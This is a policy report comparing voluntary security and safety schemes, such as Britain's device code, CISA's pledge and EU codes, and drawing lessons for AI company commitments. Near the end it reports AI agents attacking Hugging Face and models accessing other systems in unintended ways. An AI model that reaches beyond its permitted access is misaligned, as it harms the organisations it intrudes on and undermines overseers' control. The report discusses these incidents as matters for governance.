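The security company Copper Horse runs the yearly survey, and the IoT Security Foundation, an industry body, publishes it. David Rogers of Copper Horse helped draft the British code, so he has an interest in its success, but the data are public. The researchers identify manufacturers from the bestseller lists of retailers around the world, then check each manufacturer's website for a disclosure policy. The table combines Neve and Rogers' figures with the latest ones from *The State of Vulnerability Disclosure Policy Usage in Global Consumer IoT* (Panesar, Neve and colleagues, 2026).

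| Year | Manufacturers with a policy | Stage of the British rules |
|---|---|---|
| 2018 | 9.7% | Voluntary code published |
| 2019 | 13.3% | Consultation on a law |
| 2020 | 18.9% | Law announced in January |
| 2021 | 21.6% | Bill introduced |
| 2022 | 27.1% (90 of 332) | Law passed in December |
| 2023 | 24.0% (107 of 446) | Detailed regulations made |
| 2024 | 35.6% (163 of 458) | Law in force from 29 April |
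| 2025 | 40.5% (199 of 491) | Law in force all year |

In 2023 the researchers added more than 100 manufacturers, many of them lesser known, and fewer of these had a policy. The drop that year therefore does not mean that companies abandoned their policies.

Advice alone evidently did not persuade most manufacturers to adopt a disclosure policy, even though one requires little more than a web page and someone to read the messages. Nearly three quarters still had none four years after the code came out, although a law had been on the way for most of that time.

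How much the law added is less clear. Between 2018 and 2022 the share rose by about 4.4 percentage points a year. At that rate it would have reached 40% in 2025, almost exactly the actual figure. But the later samples include more of the laggards, and since 2023, when the sample was already large, the share has risen by about 8 points a year. The earlier trend is also a poor guide to what would have happened without a law, because companies knew from January 2020 that one was coming.

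The content of the policies is better evidence. British law requires manufacturers to say when a researcher can expect a reply and progress updates, and the survey counts policies with these timelines separately. The share of manufacturers with such a policy rose from 9.4% in 2023 to 21.2% in 2024 and 27.7% in 2025. The share whose policy gave no timelines fell slightly, so all of the net growth since 2023 came from policies with the timelines that the law requires. Some of the new policies mention the Act.

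The researchers also check the manufacturers of popular devices at large retailers.

| Location of retailers | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| United Kingdom | 56.1% | 73.3% | 86.4% |
| Other European countries | 56.7% | 61.4% | 77.3% |
| United States | 37.9% | 45.3% | 77.8% |

In the year the law took effect, the British figure rose by 17 points, compared with 5 in the rest of Europe and 7 in the United States. This is consistent with the law having worked, though each figure is based on only 41 to 81 entries and the sampling changed over time. The other two regions then made large gains in 2025 without a comparable law. A policy on a website is visible everywhere, so manufacturers that wrote one for Britain may have raised the figures abroad.

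Rules in other markets could also explain part of the rise. The EU's Cyber Resilience Act, adopted in October 2024, will require disclosure policies by the end of 2027. Australia's rules, which match Britain's on this point, have applied to devices made since March 2026, so companies could have been preparing for them in 2025. Consumer Reports' *More Smart Home Companies Want to Hear from Security Researchers* adds that the US standards institute, NIST, recommends such policies for consumer devices. The British law probably sped up adoption, but the survey cannot show by how much.

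The law has not produced full compliance either. In 2025, all the manufacturers of popular products at Currys, John Lewis and Argos had a policy, but only nine of 15 at Amazon UK did, more than a year after the law took effect. The global figure of 40.5% is lower partly because it includes companies that may not sell in Britain and gives little-known manufacturers the same weight as Samsung.

### Singapore's cybersecurity label

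In October 2020, Singapore's Cyber Security Agency launched a four-level labelling scheme meant to show shoppers how secure a device is. For the first level, the manufacturer declares that the device meets basic requirements much like Britain's three measures. The second adds requirements for secure design and development. For the third, an approved laboratory analyses the device's software for known weaknesses, and for the fourth it also tries to hack the device.

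Home Wi-Fi routers have had to carry the label, at the first level or above, since April 2021, but it is voluntary for other consumer devices. The stricter rule for routers is reasonable because a hacked router exposes everything connected to it.

The scheme attracted manufacturers, and more than 200 products had the label by late 2022. That total does not show what share of the market joined voluntarily, because it includes routers, for which the label was mandatory, and there is no matching count of all connected devices on sale in Singapore.

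A label can help a manufacturer sell its products at home and abroad. Shoppers may prefer a labelled camera to an unlabelled one at the same price, and a higher level lets a careful manufacturer stand out from one that did the minimum. Finland agreed to recognise Singapore's label in 2021, Germany in 2022 and South Korea in 2024, so a manufacturer can avoid repeating much of the assessment in each country. Germany accepts products from the second level upwards and Finland from the third, which gives companies a reason to go beyond the first.

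A manufacturer would not apply for a label that cost $30,000 in testing and engineering but brought only $20,000 of extra profit in Singapore. If three other countries recognized the label, and this saved the manufacturer $8,000 in each, the total benefit would be $44,000, which is more than the label's cost. Singapore is a small market, so foreign recognition may matter more to a large manufacturer than local sales do. Only manufacturers with the label get this benefit, whereas anyone can use the free testing software of Singapore's AI Verify Foundation.

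Recognition is practical only when countries have similar requirements. Omdia's *Consumer IoT Device Cybersecurity Standards, Policies, and Certification Schemes 2025* finds that the schemes in Singapore, Japan, the EU and Britain differ but mostly follow the principles of one European standard. That standard grew out of the British code and may be its most lasting effect.

### The Secure by Design pledge

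The United States chose a pledge for business software. CISA, the federal cybersecurity agency, launched it on 8 May 2024 with 68 companies. CISA's *Secure by Design Pledge* asks signatories to make a good-faith effort over one year towards seven goals:

1. More customers use multi-factor authentication, which requires a second proof of identity besides a password.
2. Fewer products have default passwords.
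3. Whole classes of vulnerability become rarer.
4. Customers install security patches more often.
5. The company publishes a vulnerability disclosure policy.
6. The company's public records of vulnerabilities are complete and timely.
7. Customers can get the evidence they need to investigate an intrusion.

The fifth goal is the most definite. The policy must allow the public to test the company's products and promise not to sue people who do so in good faith, which is more than British law requires of device makers. For most of the other goals, "measurable progress" is enough, and each company decides how to measure it. Companies that make progress should publish the details within a year, and those that make none are only encouraged to tell CISA why. According to Cybersecurity Dive, CISA's original version contained firmer commitments, but industry executives pushed back.

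The pledge gained signatories quickly, with 248 after six months and about 300 by April 2025, according to Nextgov's *CISA officials who led Secure by Design initiative resign* (2025). Bright Defense's *CISA Pledge Adds Vendor Review Signal* (2026), a blog post by a security company, reports 367 in June 2026. Many signatories, such as CrowdStrike and Palo Alto Networks, sell security products, so they had more reason than most to appear careful.

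Some companies reported specific changes. The Record's *These major software firms took CISA's secure-by-design pledge* collected accounts from five of them six months into the pledge. Fortinet had switched on automatic updates for its entry-level devices and said customers were installing more patches as a result. Microsoft had started requiring multi-factor authentication for several cloud services. Okta said it had completed three of the seven goals and that 91% of administrators used multi-factor authentication, short of its 100% target.

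Not all of this was due to the pledge. Amazon Web Services reported that nearly 700,000 customers had enrolled in multi-factor authentication for the first time, but its count began in April 2024, before the pledge existed. Its security chief said the company was already "well aligned" with the goals when it signed. Fortinet had met several of the goals before signing.

Most signatories published much less. In The Record's *CISA’s Jack Cable on secure-by-design pledge progress*, the CISA adviser who helped lead the project counted about 15 reports with concrete, measurable progress after six months, before the deadline. In June 2025, after the deadline had passed for all 68 founding signatories, CISA's *Secure by Design Progress Reports* listed only ten companies. Others may have published reports that CISA did not link to, so ten is a minimum.

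CISA states that it neither enforces the pledge nor verifies what companies say. Cable told The Record that CISA did not want to be both the organiser and the judge, and planned to have a civil society organisation assess progress independently. No such assessment appears to have been published. Cable also said that CISA would not remove companies that did nothing, because their lack of reports would be obvious on its website. Using publicity in place of a penalty is sensible, but it depends on CISA keeping the page complete.

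By the end of April 2025, the people most likely to do that had gone. Cable left when the Biden administration ended, and the two other senior advisers on the project, Bob Lord and Lauren Zabierek, resigned amid wider staff cuts. CISA's acting director said the agency's approach would "evolve" but that it remained committed to the principles. Shortly before the resignations, the software industry's main trade group had asked the White House to end "quasi-regulatory actions in cybersecurity", though it did not name the pledge.

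The government then removed the requirement that came closest to backing up the pledge. Since 2022, federal agencies had needed a formal statement from software suppliers that they followed secure development practices. Mayer Brown's *OMB Rescinds Biden-Era Software Security Memoranda* (2026) reports that the White House budget office cancelled this requirement on 23 January 2026, calling the process "unproven and burdensome". A supplier's statement was not proof of good security either, but a false one could have had legal consequences.

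If Bright Defense's figure is right, companies kept joining after all this. Signing may still help a supplier answer a customer's security questions, and government officials are now even less likely to ask what the company did after it signed.

Customers can put substantial pressure on manufacturers. Panesar and colleagues also track 48 makers of connected devices for businesses, which the British consumer law does not target, and 44 of them (92%) have a disclosure policy. Unlike most people buying a smart kettle, business customers often employ someone who knows what to ask a supplier before they buy.

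### What outsiders can check in devices and in AI

A researcher can verify Britain's three measures without the manufacturer's help, by reading its website for the disclosure policy and update period and by buying two devices to compare their passwords. Each check has a fairly clear answer, and a small team can repeat it across hundreds of companies. Several AI practices can be checked in similar ways.

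| Method of checking | Device or software practice | Similar AI practice |
|---|---|---|
| Read the company's website | Disclosure policy; stated update period | Safety framework; summary of training content; channel for reporting jailbreaks |
| Read the terms of use | Promise not to sue good-faith researchers | The same promise for people who test AI models |
| Try the product as a customer | No universal default password | Age checks on chatbots; labels on AI-generated images |
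| Examine records held by others | Complete public records of vulnerabilities | Web crawlers that obey instructions to stay away |

A website's owner can check its server logs to see whether an AI company's crawler ignored the site's instructions.

Most of the practices that matter for severe AI risks are harder to check from outside. A developer's website can't show whether it tested a model thoroughly for help with biological weapons, or whether it would really delay a launch. Outsiders also can't judge how well companies protect model weights, and the companies' low scores in this area reflected what they disclosed, not how good their security was. These practices also lack an agreed pass mark. Whether two devices share a password has a definite answer, but experts can disagree about how many attempts to break a safeguard are enough.

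A company can also adopt a visible practice without carrying it out well. Tefal printed the address of its disclosure policy in product manuals, but in 2025 the link led to an error page. The fitness company Peloton had a working policy but answered only 11% of reports within the recommended time. Panesar and colleagues call a missing policy an "insecurity canary", a warning that a company probably neglects security in other ways. Having a policy is much weaker evidence that a company's products are safe, and the same caution applies to a published AI safety framework.

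Peloton's response rate was public only because HackerOne, the company that handled its reports, publishes such figures for its clients. An AI developer could let an outside service record and publish how quickly it answers jailbreak reports. Outsiders could then measure part of how the developer handles reports without seeing the details of the jailbreaks.

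## Which design choices went with uptake and compliance

The table compares 15 of the digital schemes. "None" means a scheme lacks the feature, and "unknown" means there is no public evidence. The implementation figures measure different things, so they can't be used to rank the schemes.

| Scheme | Promise | Legal backstop | Members-only benefit | Monitor | What is published | Cost of leaving | Uptake | Implementation | Outcome |
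|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| White House AI pledge, 2023 | Eight safety promises | None | None | No official monitor | Scattered company disclosures | None | 16 companies | 53% of indicators | Unknown |
| Seoul AI commitments | Publish and follow a safety framework | None at first; some state laws since 2026 | None | No official monitor | Frameworks | None | 16 companies, later 20 | 10 of the first 16 published by about the deadline | Unknown |
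| Frontier Model Forum | Share warnings about models | None | Confidential warnings | Members | Technical reports | Loss of warnings | Six developers by 2024 | Unknown | Unknown |
| CAISI testing agreements | Give testers access to models | None | Specialist testing | CAISI | Little since 2026 | Unknown | Five developers by June 2026 | Over 40 evaluations by May 2026 | Unknown |
| EU AI code | Detailed ways to meet the AI Act | Fines since August 2026 | Easier dealings with the regulator | AI Office | Some summaries | Closer checks | 21 companies, plus xAI in part | Unknown | Unknown |
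| EU hate speech code | Review most notices within 24 hours | None at first; DSA later | Some weight under the DSA | Civil society and the Commission | Results by company | None at first; DSA scrutiny later | 12 companies by about 2022 | 40% of notices in 2016, 90% in 2020, 58% in 2025 | Unknown |
| EU disinformation code | Measures each company selects | None at first; DSA later | Some weight under the DSA | Auditors since 2025 | Company reports | None at first; DSA scrutiny later | Unknown share; Twitter left in 2023 | 12 of 32 ratings low in 2024 | Unknown |
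| GIFCT | Six membership conditions | None in the scheme | Shared hashes and alerts | GIFCT | Annual totals | Loss of hashes and alerts | 33 companies by 2024 | 24 companies and services using or joining the database | Unknown |
| Internet Watch Foundation | Remove reported abuse images | Criminal law | List of pages to block | Its analysts | Reports and removals | Loss of the list | Unknown share | Close to full in Britain | British share of known imagery fell from 18% to under 1% |
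| British home filters | Offer new customers a filter | None | None | Ofcom | Figures by provider | Unknown | All four largest providers | One provider asked only 35% of new customers | Unknown |
| Australian online safety codes | Rules for each part of the industry | Standards and fines | None | eSafety | Codes and some reviews | No opt-out | Compulsory | 20 of 50 AI products visibly preparing in March 2026 | Unknown |
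| Australian misinformation code | Minimum commitments plus options | None | None | Industry committee and ACMA | Annual reports | None apparent | Eight companies | Unknown | Unknown |
| US children's privacy programmes | Follow approved privacy rules | FTC penalties | Safe harbour | Private certifiers | Member lists since 2025 | Loss of safe harbour | About 4% of apps in one study | Unknown | No clear sign of better privacy |
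| British device code | 13 security guidelines | None until 2024 | None | Outside researchers | Yearly survey | None until 2024 | Two companies at launch | 27% had a disclosure policy in 2022, 41% in 2025 | Unknown |
| CISA software pledge | Progress on seven goals | None | None | No official monitor | Company reports | None | About 300 companies by April 2025 | 10 companies listed with progress reports in June 2025 | Unknown |

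Most uptake figures are counts rather than percentages because nobody has agreed on how many companies should have joined. Outcomes are unknown for 13 of the 15 entries. The comparison therefore gives some evidence about which designs got companies to join and keep their promises, but very little about which ones made people safer.

### A credible backstop

Companies usually did more when they faced a penalty they could still avoid. Australian industry associations improved their drafts after the regulator rejected them, and hosting companies in Britain remove abuse images quickly because they risk prosecution if they don't. AI developers seem to respond to the same pressure. Sources at leading companies told Axios that they were cooperating with the White House, and Axios reported that the labs saw a need to do so "to avoid more draconian steps" (*New frontier of AI forces Trump's heavy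 hand*, 2026).

However, a backstop can lead companies to promise less. Platforms dropped 31% of their measures under the EU disinformation code shortly before those commitments became subject to audit. A law may also stop motivating companies once it is certain, as may have happened with hate speech reviews in 2022. Australia's codes avoided much of this problem because companies could influence the rules but couldn't opt out of them.

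### Precise and checkable measures

Setting a deadline and requiring a visible product seem to help. Four companies published safety frameworks just as the Seoul deadline arrived. Wang and colleagues recommend precise goals and note that a 2024 White House pledge against image-based sexual abuse already matched some of their advice, but they did not score how well companies kept it.

A precise promise may be about the wrong thing. British internet providers could keep their promise by offering filters that few customers used. In AI, the right measure may not exist yet. *What AI Companies Can Learn From Social Media's Tribulations* (Carozza and Nossel, 2025) reports that Meta has roughly 80 pages of rules for its social networks but just over three for its AI. Carozza and Nossel both sit on the Oversight Board, which Meta created to review its moderation decisions. Social media companies worked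 out their rules over years of scandals and disputes, and a pledge that set the details of AI testing now would probably need rewriting soon. It seems safer to specify what a company must show and when, and to let the test methods change.

### Independent monitoring

Public monitoring can expose a broken promise, as Ofcom's figures on Virgin Media's filters did.

But independent checks have also failed, for example under Responsible Care and at TRUSTe. The Better Business Bureau had a stronger record, which suggests that how strict a check is matters more than who pays for it.

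A monitor also needs officials who take its findings seriously, because an audit is unlikely to worry a company that knows the government dismisses the auditor. Eastland reports in *Trump backs independent AI audits in shift toward stronger safety measures* that Trump administration officials distrusted the groups best suited to evaluate AI models, partly because of their ties to effective altruism, a movement whose supporters generally favour slower AI development. David Sacks, the president's former AI adviser, had called outside assessments "pseudoscience".

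### Benefits reserved for members

GIFCT offers its members a shared database and alerts, and four platforms published their first transparency reports while working towards membership. This is some evidence that a useful benefit can persuade companies to meet entry conditions.

If the conditions for earning a benefit are weak, it may mainly attract companies that want to look better than they are, as TRUSTe's seal apparently did. When the benefit is safety information, withholding it from outsiders can also leave the public exposed, as when the Buffalo video spread on a site outside GIFCT. Recognition abroad, which Singapore's security label brings, is a safer reward because nobody is endangered when a company goes without it.

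### How much each company signs up to

Letting companies sign only parts of a code brought xAI into the EU's AI code, but it also let platforms drop awkward measures from the disinformation code. Partial signing seems safer when the parts are large.

Separate commitments for companies with different roles, which Wang and colleagues recommend, would spare companies irrelevant promises without letting a developer drop inconvenient ones.

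The Internet Watch Foundation's record suggests that a scheme is easier to run when it targets a narrow, agreed harm. The drawback is that a government could do well on its chosen target and still neglect a more serious harm. Axios' *How Trump's AI strategy is taking shape* (2026) describes current US policy as focused on cybersecurity and national security "rather than broader AI safety concerns".

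### Public money, staff and powers

The well-funded UK AISI has kept publishing its findings, while CAISI, which has far less money and no permanent leader, has stopped. But public money isn't essential for a scheme to last, since the Internet Watch Foundation has run mostly on industry fees since 1996. Companies also seem willing to join a scheme without active officials, since CISA's pledge apparently kept gaining signatories after the people who ran it had left. It's hard to say how much those signatures mean, though.

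An agency can also lose its role without losing its staff. Axios' *AI+ Government* reports that the June 2026 executive order on AI gave CAISI no role, and that the Commerce Department declined to explain why.

Officials with a seat in a partnership seem to achieve more when they have legal powers, as Australia's eSafety Commissioner did and the ministers who chaired Britain's child safety council did not. But officials may use a seat to press companies informally, as critics say the European Commission did over hate speech. Powers defined in law limit officials as well as companies, and a company can challenge those powers in court.

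Company-appointed councils are a weak alternative. Carozza and Nossel recall that Elon Musk announced a new moderation council when he bought Twitter, then dissolved the existing one two months later. They add that OpenAI's advisory council on mental health is "non-binding" and that all but one of its members are based in North America.

### Where the choices conflict

Schemes with stricter terms tend to attract fewer signatories. The Better Business Bureau's stricter seal had about a third as many websites as TRUSTe's, and Meta rejected the EU's AI code as going too far. Governments often respond by asking for less. CISA softened its pledge after executives objected, and the White House cut the period for voluntary model testing from 90 days to 30. Politico, quoted in Semafor's *Trump signs AI order after delay* (2026), called that cut the AI industry's "latest victory" against heavier oversight.

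Suppose ten companies would sign an easy pledge and each adopt two new safety measures because of it, while only five would sign a stricter pledge but each adopt six. The stricter pledge would produce 30 new measures instead of 20, but it would still be the worse choice if the most dangerous developer was one of the five that would sign only the easy one. Because there are so few frontier developers, which companies stay out matters more than how many do.

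Publicity also discourages candour. The Digital Trust and Safety Partnership got companies to admit weaknesses by keeping their individual scores private, but this protected the weakest member from public pressure. One compromise would be to give a regulator the full results and publish less detail.

### How far to trust the comparison

Eight features that a scheme either has or lacks can combine in 256 ways, and the table contains only 15 schemes. Several of the features tend to occur together. Australia's online safety codes have a backstop, a public monitor and a regulator with defined powers, so their results can't show which of these features were responsible.

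Companies also choose whether to join, and much of what signatories report may be existing practice. Suppose 70% of signatories already tested their models before a pledge and 90% do so a year later, while the share among other companies rises from 30% to 45%. The signatories can report 90% compliance, but their testing rate rose by only 5 percentage points more than that of other companies. Even that difference might have another cause, such as pressure from customers.

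Gamper-Rabindran and Finger corrected for self-selection in their study of Responsible Care, and found no sign that the programme had reduced pollution.

Research on AI pledges has not yet established which design choices improve uptake or compliance. Wang and colleagues found that members of the Frontier Model Forum scored higher than other signatories, but they present this only as a correlation.

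*Beyond Training* (2026) compares four ways of governing AI models while they are in use and rates self-regulation the weakest. Of its 20 ratings for self-regulation, one is a "lever", 12 are "supporting", four are "irrelevant" and three are "blocks". The lever is monitoring a model's written reasoning. The three blocked mechanisms all need a trusted outsider to verify a company's claims, but the paper defines self-regulation as having no independent certifier, so these blocks follow largely from the definition. The ratings are also judgements about feasibility, not measurements of what companies did. The paper supports the case for outside verification but can't show how much difference a verifier would make.

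The most useful evidence comes from comparing Sky's filters with its rivals', DIGI's binding codes with its voluntary one, and the device survey's results before and after Britain's law. None of these comparisons is a clean experiment, but each is better evidence than a signatory's own account.

### Do voluntary schemes prepare for law or delay it?

OpenAI argues in *a blueprint for a federal framework* that the White House commitments and the partnerships with CAISI prepare for a future safety framework, and counts them among its "building blocks". According to Khan (2026), in *MARKUP Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*, the blueprint would also turn recent and pending state laws into federal ones. OpenAI would find such a law fairly easy to follow because it already does much of what the law would require, but that doesn't make its argument wrong.

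Britain's device security code is the best example of voluntary guidelines becoming law, because its three most important ones later did. California likewise requires safety frameworks, which AI companies had first promised in Seoul.

Critics reply that a pledge lets politicians look active while they put off legislation. Representative Lori Trahan, who co-wrote the draft Great American AI Act, wants the largest developers to publish safety frameworks, comply with them and submit to outside audits. She says no federal agency has "clear authority to step in when something goes wrong", in remarks quoted in the LessWrong post *trump signs executive order for ai testing prior to frontier*. The 2023 pledge was meant to last until regulations covered the same issues, according to Wang and colleagues, but three years later Congress had not passed any.

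The September 2026 accord is the clearest case for the critics. Eastland describes it as an attempt to sidestep new government rules. Duball, in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*, calls it a stopgap and reports that President Trump continues to oppose federal legislation. But Congress was already deadlocked, so the accord may have made up for a lack of federal legislation rather than caused it.

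The British device code provided the text for a good law, but the first enforceable rules came five and a half years after the final code, and most manufacturers had no disclosure policy in the meantime. This suggests that voluntary schemes can improve a law that a government already intends to pass, but are much less likely to lead a government to legislate in the first place.

### How AI differs from content moderation

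British researchers checked 491 device manufacturers in 2025, while six companies signed the White House accord. There are few enough leading AI developers for a president to meet them all at once, which makes agreement easier. But if one refuses, a large part of the industry is left out, and officials may hesitate to punish a company whose technology they need.

Anyone can report a hateful post and check whether the platform removes it. The worst AI risks may be harder to see, because a model that could help someone build a weapon looks like any other until somebody uses it that way. Some AI harms are visible, such as those involving chatbots and teenagers. Outsiders can test these products much as they test a social network, so the methods used on social networks should work better for these harms than for hidden ones. Only the developer can give outsiders the access they need to test an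 unreleased model.

AI products also spread faster. Vykhrest (2025), in *What the AI Safety Debate Can Learn from the Techlash*, notes that ChatGPT reached 100 million users in two months, whereas platforms set up GIFCT only after Islamic State material had been online for years. She adds that AI systems can make decisions and act, and that one company often develops a model while another builds the product. A developer's promise may therefore cover little of how a customer uses the model.

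National security increases the state's role and reduces the public's. Skadden's *New AI Executive Order Calls for Frontier Model Security, Early Government Access* (2026) explains that the June order requires a classified process for benchmarking models. Monitors of hate speech could publish almost everything they found, but AI testers often have good reasons to withhold findings.

US law generally shields platforms from liability for what users post, but Carozza and Nossel say legal experts largely agree that AI companies will have no such protection for what their models write. Duball reports that OpenAI already faces a class action over its agents' attack on Hugging Face, and that Anthropic warned investors of "significant and unpredictable legal claims". If courts accept such claims, AI developers will face liability that social media companies have mostly escaped in the United States,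 which may benefit the public.

### The 2026 accord, feature by feature

| Feature | The White House accord in December 2026 |
|---|---|
| Credible backstop | No penalty; the text says a law may make sense later, but the president opposes one |
| Precise measures | Dates for teams, auditors and standards; the standards themselves are still missing |
| Independent monitoring | Outside auditors that each company chooses; reports go to its own board committee |
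| Members-only benefit | Little beyond a say in the shared standards |
| Signing in parts | Not offered; every company accepts all four layers |
| Narrow, agreed harm | Mostly broad, with one narrower item on models that access other systems |
| Public funding and staff | A federal task force with a 120-day deadline; budget unknown |
| Government seat | Officials meet the companies but have no stated power to reject their standards |

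The accord does best on completeness and dates, but even its commitments are slightly ambiguous. Eastland points out that under the accord companies "should" adopt the four layers, while The Western Journal quotes a later sentence in which the signatories say they are "committed to doing this".

A greater weakness is that the auditors assess whether controls are "operating as intended", so a company whose controls are designed to do little could pass. The minimum standards due by 31 January 2027 could fix this, but the companies themselves will write them.

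The task force's job is to coordinate federal policy so that the United States keeps its lead in AI, according to *Kdo ohlídá umělou inteligenci?* (iDNES.cz, 2026), so it is not an obvious substitute for a regulator. *White House's AI task force gets to work* (Gold, 2026) reports that it adopted its charter on 15 October, which started the 120-day period. That gives it until about 12 February, nearly two weeks after the companies' standards are due. It has also commissioned a report on AI risk from the president's science advisers, with "model control and accountability" as one of three subjects. Officials could use that report to judge the standards, but the companies would not have to accept their judgment.

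Public opinion may provide some pressure in place of a law. Eastland cites a Quinnipiac University poll in which more than seven in ten voters preferred candidates who support stricter limits on AI. Such support could make the threat of legislation more believable under a future Congress or president.

The promise about models that access other systems in unintended ways is the most likely to produce a measurable result. Infosecurity Magazine's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* notes that three of the six signatories, Anthropic, Meta and OpenAI, had already disclosed such incidents. An intrusion is much easier to recognise than a vague failure of "alignment", and the organisation that suffers it may report it even if the developer doesn't. If the companies published every incident under a common definition, outsiders could follow the numbers from year to year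 and compare signatories with Microsoft and Amazon, which did not sign, though two companies make a very small comparison group.
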